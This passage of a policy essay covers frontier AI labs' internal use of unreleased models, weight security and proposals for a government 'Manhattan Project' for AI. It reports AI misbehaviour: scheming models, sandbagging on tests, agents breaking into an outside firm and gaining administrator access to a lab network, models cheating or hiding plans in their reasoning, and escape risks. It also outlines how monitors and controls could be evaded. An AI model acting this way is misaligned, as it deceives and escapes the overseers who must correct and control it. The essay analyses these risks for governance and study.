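The disagreement is partly about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption as the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. By that definition, a company has adopted its own unreleased model once its programmers work with it, so internal use already falls within the stage where Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm. On that reading, METR could accept much of their theory and point out that deployment begins before release.

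*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, uses "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. The second definition is better suited to safety rules, because a model that is helping to train its successor is no less influential after its public release.

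Even if internal use counts as deployment, the factors that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow deployment are weaker inside an AI company. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, avoid lawsuits and fit new software into old routines. An AI company's programmers understand the tool, already work on computers and can often find out within minutes whether a piece of code runs.

The larger disagreement is over how much a model can do from inside one company. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers develop superhuman AI in relative isolation. In the essay, progress depends on what people learn from using AI in the world. Self-driving cars, for example, needed more than two decades because engineers had to test each improvement safely before they could collect data for the next.

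AI research falls between software and self-driving cars. An agent can write and test code inside the company's network, but it can't speed up a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A model that improved mainly at AI research might advance a long way without outsiders noticing, but one that needed results from hospitals or factories could not.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could rely on controlling AI whose goals might be wrong.

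During a test, agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside firm, and harmed it. The break-in is evidence against the strictest version of the deployment thesis, because it shows that a model can reach the outside world without having customers. It is still consistent with the claim that most harm comes after deployment, and better-secured computers, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have limited the damage.

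### How companies use models before release

Companies have sometimes kept their best models to themselves for months. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. The interval may have shortened since. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

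Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a recent, well-documented case. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. When it announced the model, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help, and Anthropic feared that a general release would lead to more attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

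Before staff could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review, which included checking whether the model was deliberately doing badly in tests to hide dangerous abilities. METR had asked for this kind of early testing. The review was far shorter than the period over which Narayanan and Kapoor expect an organisation to build trust in an AI system before relying on it.

Companies already use models to help build their successors. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its programming tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's own development, and that it made them four times as productive on average. This self-reported figure does not mean that research as a whole went four times as fast, since staff still had to wait for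 experiments and chips.

Some staff work with "helpful-only" models, which follow harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much AI helped people with virology laboratory procedures. That version would be more useful to a malicious employee than any commercially available model.

A few models may never reach the public. The company Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier model to itself. They think other companies may also withhold models, because one that can do a researcher's job could be worth more to its owner than the fees rivals would pay to use it.

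METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

### How an internal model could do harm

Stix and colleagues think internal models could be riskier than public ones. The company may have tested them less thoroughly, and it may apply weaker safeguards because restrictions that protect customers can hinder researchers. Internal models may also be able to read confidential code, change it and run it on the company's chips. If several agents do this at once, they may produce code faster than anyone can review it.

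In the first of the paper's two scenarios, the company loses control of a model that is "scheming", which means pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically. The theory is that some things, such as more computing power or not being shut down, help with almost any long task, so a model trained to finish such tasks might come to seek those things without being asked. If the company then used the model for research, the model could influence the code and data from which the next one learns. Each new model would take over more of the research, and people would understand less and less of it.

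In the second scenario, the model does what its owners want, but nobody outside the company knows how powerful those owners have become. A company that automated its research could pull far ahead of its rivals and gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic government. Officials would have no warning and little time to respond.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some of their description is speculative because companies reveal so little. They cite experiments in which models schemed, though incompetently and in artificial settings. These experiments show that scheming is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary work or whether a company would catch it.

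Delaney and colleagues set out the risks in a form companies could use to report to regulators. They separate misbehaviour by an AI agent from misuse by an employee or contractor. Either could involve sabotaging AI research, carrying out something like a large cyberattack, or sending the model's weights out of the company. For each, the company has to consider means, motive and opportunity.

| Source of harm | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
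|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Could it do serious damage without the monitors noticing? | Does it misbehave when it appears to be unobserved? | Which systems can it reach, and who checks its work? |
| Insider | How much more could they do with this model than with a public one? | What do background checks and past security violations show? | How many people have access, and does anyone review their use? |

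A company can argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm, because the company's controls would stop it, or because it has no inclination to do harm. The first argument becomes less convincing with each new model. The second holds only as long as the company keeps trying to break its own controls. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies will eventually depend most on the third, which is the hardest to establish because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

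A model's written reasoning can reveal its intentions, but training can make this evidence unreliable. A model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down while still carrying it out. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally scored models, including Mythos Preview, on their written reasoning during training. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the Mythos Preview incident had affected the finished model's reasoning.

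Delaney and colleagues would require a company to show that an internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public, rather than prove that the model is harmless. This standard is practical, since nobody can prove that a risk is zero, but it becomes easier to meet whenever a company releases a more dangerous model. A company could also make many small changes that each seem acceptable but together produce a much riskier model. Delaney and colleagues propose quarterly reports partly to catch this.

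### What the law requires and leaves out

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover internal use to some extent. The comparison below follows Delaney and colleagues' reading of the texts.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of frontier models | Companies that have signed the code |
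| Duty on internal use | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that evades oversight | Assess whether a model could automate AI research; protect against insiders and against models that copy themselves out or sabotage work |
| Regular information | A report on internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | An account to the EU's AI Office of how the company uses a model, including to develop other models |

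The two American laws have substantially the same wording. Both expect a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the business, rather than waiting until public release. But they set no minimum standard for the plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply by describing it accurately and carrying it out.

In Europe, the main uncertainty is whether the law covers internal use. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the development and use of the most powerful models, but does not specify whether a developer's own use counts. The code of practice partly resolves this by defining "use" to include use by the company that signed it. A company that has not signed must still show that it complies with the act, but could argue that the act does not cover internal use.

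SB 53 also gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code allows two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a company must report or publish. A company could therefore submit its report on time and still leave out how long its agents work without supervision, or what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose both. They also ask how much of a company's internal computing goes to running these models, since a sudden increase may mean the company is automating its research.

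Companies have reasons to withhold such details. A rival could use them to work out a company's research plans, and a thief or a misaligned model could use them to learn how to avoid the monitors. Disclosure might also speed up competition, because a company that learns its rival has moved chips into automated research may do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and sending the details to regulators or trusted outside auditors. Delaney and colleagues would likewise put safeguards against insiders in a confidential annex.

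Confidential reports to a regulator would answer most of the security objections but meet only part of METR's demand, because the public would still have to trust the regulator to understand the reports and act on them.

Some other duties apply only if a company releases a model. According to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. New York will have the same requirement from the start of 2027.

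### Whether delaying release makes people safer

The AI Futures Project argues that keeping a dangerous model from the public as a precaution can make matters worse if the company continues to use it internally. Staff and agents will use the model to build a better one, and the more of the research it does, the more it can shape its successor's goals. If those goals are wrong, the successor will already have them when the company considers releasing it. By then the successor may be able to pass safety tests dishonestly or escape from the company, and competition will be pushing the company to release it anyway.

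When companies use AI models internally before releasing them, the public falls behind. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one six months later. Outsiders will always be two models behind the company's staff. Politicians and voters will judge AI by the older models, and independent researchers will study them, while only a small number of people have access to the newest one.

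When the AI Futures Project published its argument, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for four months, but the public still had no access to it. The US government had also delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The AI Futures Project tentatively advises delaying a release only if the company also slows its development and internal use. It thinks companies with models that can do nearly all AI research should release them before using them for their own research.

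Releasing a model also gives it to people who want to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying release probably reduces this danger in the short term. It considers the effect over several years unclear, because defenders benefit from access too, and society can prepare better for new abilities that arrive gradually than for ones that arrive all at once. It adds that defending against a new pathogen is probably harder than defending against hacking, but that a company can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much.

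Releasing a model also lets rivals use it for their own research or train their models on its answers. More dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, and the leading company's head start would shrink. The AI Futures Project calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of its proposal, but still thinks the benefits of release are greater.

The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That judgment is open to question because it sets a very high bar for holding a model back. A model that helps criminals break into widely used browsers could do enormous damage without endangering civilisation. Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity partners first, which gave them a chance to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. The project guesses that such limited releases lose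 most of the benefits of a public one, which is plausible for public understanding but much less so for fixing software.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour wide access to AI, although they disagree with the AI Futures Project about almost everything else. They worry about a few companies holding too much power and want defenders to have good tools. They see no comparable need to slow down work inside companies, because they do not expect AI research there to produce a system beyond human control.

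Delaying a model's release is easiest to justify when the delay is short, gives defenders time to prepare, and applies to the company's own riskiest uses of the model. Rules that apply only on release give companies no reason to restrain those uses, and may encourage them to keep a model private. SB 53 reduces that incentive a little by requiring quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, whether or not the company releases the model.

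## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

A company that keeps a model from the public still has to stop thieves from copying it. Some Americans doubt that any company can do this against a foreign government, and want the federal government to take charge of developing the most advanced AI, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1942. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person, or the superintelligence that might follow it.

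The Manhattan Project was enormous, secret and owned by the state. A government could copy any one of these features without the others, and the proposals differ in which features they include.

### What each proposal borrows

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published online in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking information, after he wrote a memo criticising its security. In part IV, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their work. The quotation marks are his, and suggest that the companies would have little choice.

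Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's dealings with aircraft makers such as Boeing, rather than outright nationalisation. He points out that private companies would have a far larger role than in nuclear weapons work, where no company may possess a finished bomb. He also rejects the wartime practice of hiding the project from Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge. He keeps the budget, the guarded site and a military chain of command from the 1940s project.

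In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The commission wanted long government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Its plan resembles the Manhattan Project in its haste and public funding, but would leave the companies in place.

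*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) puts more weight on secrecy. The Harris brothers, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and staff at AI companies. They call for a new data centre with security built in from the start, and for covert operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. They also want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person can use a superintelligence unchecked.

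The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, describing it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and to train AI models that help plan and run experiments in fields including nuclear fusion and biotechnology. OpenAI, Google and other companies signed up as partners. The mission uses AI to speed up science and does not aim to build AGI, so it resembles the Manhattan Project less than the administration's comparison suggests.

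| Proposal | Scale | Ownership | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Trillions of dollars | Joint venture of companies under government direction | Guarded site and strict vetting, but Congress informed |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Public funding and long contracts | Mostly private | Little emphasis |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | At least one very large new data centre | Several options, from contracts to nationalisation | Central, with covert action against rivals |
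| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Existing government laboratories and computers | Government platform with private partners | Controlled access to sensitive data |

Spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project no longer requires a government. At its peak, the project cost 0.4 per cent of American national income a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the equivalent today at about 100 billion dollars, roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, a private data-centre programme that OpenAI helps to lead.

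State ownership of AI is harder to justify than state ownership of the bomb was. Armies depend on steel, electricity and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep only the final steps of making weapons secret. They could treat AI the same way if turning a general model into a weapon takes much more work. This approach would be less secure if the model could do that work itself, because anyone who had the model would already have most of what they needed to make the weapon.

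Aschenbrenner's political forecast has not come true so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's technical predictions had come true or were on course, but that the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened chip export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so the political forecast could still come true.

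### How a theft could erase a lead

Security is the main reason advocates give for involving the government at all. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The file is then two trillion bytes, or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, and a connection of one gigabit per second carries a billion bits each second, so copying the file takes

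(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds

or about four and a half hours. A thief who started after the staff went home could finish before they came back.

A company can defend itself by limiting the connection to ten megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed. By the same calculation, the copy then takes more than 18 days, which gives somebody time to notice. For this reason, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, considers the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. The limit does not stop a thief who can reach the machines and copy the weights onto a drive.

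The value of a stolen AI model far exceeds the effort of stealing it. RAND cites estimates of 78 million dollars for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words that models process).

In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. A country that was years behind could run thousands of copies and build the next model as quickly as the original owner. The United States would have expected to spend part of a one- or two-year lead making its own systems safe. If the theft cut that lead to a month or two, he argues, it would have to skip that work or risk coming second.

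It is difficult to say how much foreign governments have already taken. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that insiders told them of regular thefts of model weights. The insiders are anonymous and the published report is partly redacted, so outsiders cannot check these claims. In one public case, a Google engineer took AI trade secrets by pasting code into a notes program on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. According to Aschenbrenner, he was caught only because he then drew attention by starting companies in China. In another case, somebody posted the weights of a Meta model online in 2023 after the company had shared them with researchers. A lack of further public cases would be weak evidence that little else has been taken, since the Manhattan Project's officials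 also believed, wrongly, that they had lost nothing substantial.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers wanted to give companies and governments a common way to describe how well an AI model's weights are protected. They interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

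| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
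| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Some of the methods are cheap. A 180-dollar USB cable can give an attacker full control of the device it is plugged into. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states. The experts agreed fairly well about what ordinary criminals could do, but much less about states, whose best operations usually stay secret. SL5 is the least certain level because nobody outside a few intelligence agencies knows everything it would have to withstand.

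An attacker at this level can use many methods at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a scenario in which hackers attack the network while recruiters approach staff of every rank and a third team tampers with hardware before delivery. Specialists might also work out details of a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The usual proposal is to keep the weights in guarded data centres with no outside connection, check the origin of every component and require two people to approve sensitive actions. But isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges on a network with no link to the internet.

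A company that sells access to its models cannot isolate them, because customers have to reach them online. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to stop people from extracting an AI system's weights if the system is connected to the internet. A government that wanted SL5 for its best model might therefore have to keep that model off the market. Nevo also thinks people exaggerate how much SL5 would restrict staff, since most employees never need to read the full weights and only small teams would have to work under the strictest rules.

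No public evidence shows that any company is near SL5 in late 2026. An undated summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research. Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025 to stop criminal groups, but did not claim to stop a state targeting it specifically. OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research networks in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence service might have been able to do the same. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is developing a standard that companies could adopt, and that company security teams are trying to improve security without slowing their researchers down.

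### What guarding the weights leaves exposed

A rival that cannot steal a model may still be able to build a similar one using stolen research. The research is the easiest thing to take, because a good idea can be explained in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of better methods has the same effect as an eightfold increase in chips. Aschenbrenner thinks these ideas matter more than the weights of today's models, and that a company could protect them because only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough. He says some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

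Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider the task possible but expensive. They define five security levels for ideas, matching those for weights. The first two require little beyond good ordinary practice. The top two require restricting researchers' travel and communication and moving their work into shielded rooms. A company might need the government's help to reach them. At every level above the first, the main tool is stricter compartmentalization. Compartmentalization would not stop a spy among Aschenbrenner's few dozen people, just as it did not stop Fuchs, because the spy would need the details to do the job.

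Staff can also take what they know to another employer. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance had written to nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper, offering senior jobs. A government can forbid a weapons scientist to work for a foreign power, but strict rules may deter people from joining. AI Frontiers quotes Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, who expects top engineers to choose a start-up over a job in rural North Dakota. Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, by one measure, and many might fail or refuse the vetting. Excluding them would protect some secrets but lose much talent, much as excluding every left-wing physicist would have in 1943.

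A competitor can also learn from a strong model's answers through distillation, which involves asking it a large number of questions and training a weaker model to give similar replies. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. The owner can watch for suspicious customers, but distillation requires no break-in and works on any widely available model.

Finally, some developers publish the weights of their own models for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He could reply that the gap is small because their ideas leaked. The estimate also compares only released models, so a company that holds back its best model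 may have a longer lead. But if others can independently match a model within months, even perfect security for its weights would preserve the company's lead for only a few months.

Security also slows daily work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers under strong protection who wait for approval to run an experiment or use a tool, and cannot export results that might reveal something about the weights. Aschenbrenner accepts that a careful company might work 10 per cent more slowly and lose ground to careless competitors. He argues that the country would still gain, because research at 90 per cent of full speed is better than research that rivals steal at once. This is a good argument for making every company follow the same security rules, but a weaker one for merging them, since a law could impose the rules on separate companies.

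### Whether a project would provoke an attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but reject his proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when they wrote it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the project as a desert compound that satellites could easily see and missiles could reach. According to the paper, China would have to assume that the project's success would mean permanent American dominance and that its failure might mean an AI nobody controls, and would be unlikely to wait for the outcome.

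"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains both the United States and China. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then have an insider secretly sabotage a training run, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building them normally, and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

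Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by assuming, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If American security is poor, China steals the work and keeps up, so the United States gains nothing by racing. If American security is good, China cannot keep up by stealing and has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

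They see only three ways out. China might not realise what is at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay hidden, which is unlikely because it would use so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might believe that it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

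Advocates have some answers to the objection that a government project would provoke rivals. Aschenbrenner wants to pair the project with an offer like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States would share peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence aggressively against countries that gave up their own projects. Another answer is that private projects already provoke rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", and a rival that feared superintelligence would have as much reason to sabotage a private data centre as a public one. A government project would still be a clearer signal of hostile intent, especially if it included the covert operations that Harris and Harris recommend, because China could then expect attacks on its own laboratories.

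### When holding back makes sense

The critics disagree about what should replace a race. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt that would begin once AI reached certain abilities, because armies want those abilities and nobody could verify compliance. Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify an agreement, because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

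| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let p be the American estimate of the chance that China holds back. With these payoffs, holding back is worth 10p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so the United States should hold back if it puts the chance that China will do the same above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

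The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 2 points given for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the United States should hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that China would too. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice however much the two countries trusted each other. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they think even a winner would probably face war, an AI it could not control or tyranny at home. Aschenbrenner expects a careful American winner to avoid these, so he would give racing alone a much higher value. They cannot settle their disagreement with game theory, because it is about the dangers that determine the points.

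Katzke and Futerman also concede that a government could race despite knowing the risk. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they regard the two outcomes as equally bad. Leaders who care most about national survival would go ahead, even though losing control would be a catastrophe for everyone.

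### Scrutiny and power at home

A government that wins the race might become a danger to its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controls a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower everyone at home, which would make a coup much easier. They consider a project run quickly, in secret and without public input the worst way to create such power, and argue that it would undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

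Aschenbrenner fears the same thing if companies build superintelligence. He writes that a chief executive, or perhaps even an unvetted employee, could then overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American army for more than two centuries, while the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also argues that a single project could slow down for safety when it needed to, which is hard for competing companies.

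He has a good point about the companies, but the restraints he trusts work best when people know what they are restraining. Most of Congress voted to fund the bomb in 1944 without knowing it. His proposals to brief Congress and have the Senate confirm officials would avoid the worst of this, though the few politicians who were briefed would still depend on the project for their information.

Secrecy would also affect safety research. Outsiders know about the warnings OpenAI missed in 2026 because the company published a report and let three independent researchers examine the records. A secret project could hire inspectors with security clearances, but other scientists could not check their work, and an agent's escape might stay classified for decades. Compartmentalization could also make accidents more likely, as it did at Oak Ridge, if a team that found dangerous behavior in a model was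 not allowed to warn the team using it.

### The race against Germany

Haydn Belfield, who studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge, points out that Germany barely competed with the Manhattan Project, though advocates of an AI version tend to remember it as a race that the right side won. In June 1942, about two months before the US Army set up its project, Germany decided against a large effort to build a bomb. Speer and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the German arms industry needed the workers and materials for other weapons. German research continued on a small scale, and Allied scientists kept working because they feared a German bomb.

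Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since a country at peace would have been unlikely to spend so much on an uncertain idea. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. This is guesswork, and some government might have built a bomb soon after the war anyway, since Britain had concluded in 1941 that one was feasible.

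Nobody on the Allied side could know, however, whether Germany would build a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, Heisenberg was one of the best physicists alive, and Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Preparing for a German bomb that never came would waste money and hasten a dangerous invention, but the Allies might lose the war if they ignored one that did come. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew.

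His argument is stronger for the last year of the war. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he left. Belfield describes him as the only scientist to resign for that reason, and says that officials pressed him to keep the reason to himself. By then the other scientists had spent years on the work and were close to finishing, and the war with Japan had given the government another use for the bomb, so the programme continued even though the rival that had prompted it had turned out to be harmless.

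Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that Fermi's silence about graphite sent German physicists down the wrong path and ruined their chances. If he is right, secrecy contributed to the pessimism that led Germany to give up. But Germany also lacked time, labour and materials, so the silence probably mattered less than he suggests.

The United States made a similar mistake after the war. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the government rushed to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40. American officials had earlier made the opposite mistake, when they expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb and it took four.

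Belfield therefore wants governments to find out whether they are in a race before they join it. They could watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, the sign Flerov noticed in 1942, and track where advanced chips go and what rivals spend on them. The evidence about China is mixed. Harris and Harris say China has announced infrastructure spending of about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for prices, which they say "could be viewed" as the start of a national effort to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner, however, wrote in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how much AGI would matter, and relied on this to argue that American companies still had time to improve their security.

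Chinese companies are competing to build good models, but most of their known frontier models have open weights, which would be odd if their government hoped to monopolise the technology. China could be keeping better models secret, and the United States has a strong interest in finding out. Openly declaring a race would be a poor way to do so, because China might respond by starting the programme the Americans feared.

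## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Supporters and opponents of a state AI project both appeal to the history of the atomic bomb, as do people with quite different plans. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested one to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The usual justifications for the comparison are the scale of the possible harm and the mixture of peaceful and military uses. The differences repeatedly noted are that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that private companies build it.

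| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must contain | Fissile material, designs, radiation from accidents and tests | Live organisms, methods for altering them | Weights, research ideas, the actions of agents |
| Can it copy itself or act? | No | It multiplies in a host but cannot plan | Agents can act on a network, and anyone with access can copy the weights |
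| Is there a scarce input? | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Rarely, since a trace of culture is enough | Advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a copy |
| Who owns the work? | Governments | Governments, universities and companies | Mostly competing companies |
| Is there a clear moment of completion? | Yes, a successful test | Only for a particular experiment | No |
| How quickly does failure show? | At once for an explosion, years for a theft | Days or weeks, if doctors recognise the disease | Minutes to months, depending on the monitoring |

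Some harm from AI may have no obvious starting point. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford University centre for international security, compares AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, rather than to nuclear explosions. It argues that equating AI with a sudden attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

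### What the builders knew in advance

The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project already knew why a bomb ought to work. In their essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (c. 2019), Martin and Halina point out that the project could draw on half a century of atomic physics and had to add very little to it. Most of the project's money went on engineering problems, such as separating uranium and getting plutonium to detonate properly. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment.

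Their argument about money is out of date. They wrote that no single AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget, but the backers of Stargate have since promised several times that sum every year. Models also improved enormously even though nobody found the missing theory. This makes the lack of a theory more worrying for safety, because companies can now build powerful systems without being able to predict what those systems will do.

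Konopinski's group knew too little about nitrogen fusion in 1946, so it assumed the worst. It could do this because the laws of physics limit how much energy a reaction can release. AI developers have no equivalent limit. They can forecast roughly how far a longer training run will reduce a model's average error, but not which abilities or habits the model will develop. OpenAI's research model, for example, learned to cheat even though OpenAI never set out to teach it to. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, and good behavior in a test does not establish that a model will always behave well.

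Bomb designers were surprised too. Los Alamos abandoned its first plutonium design because the material would have started to react too early, and the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked how lithium-7 would add to the explosion. But these surprises affected only whether a bomb exploded and how powerfully, and no test revealed that a bomb was also good at something else.

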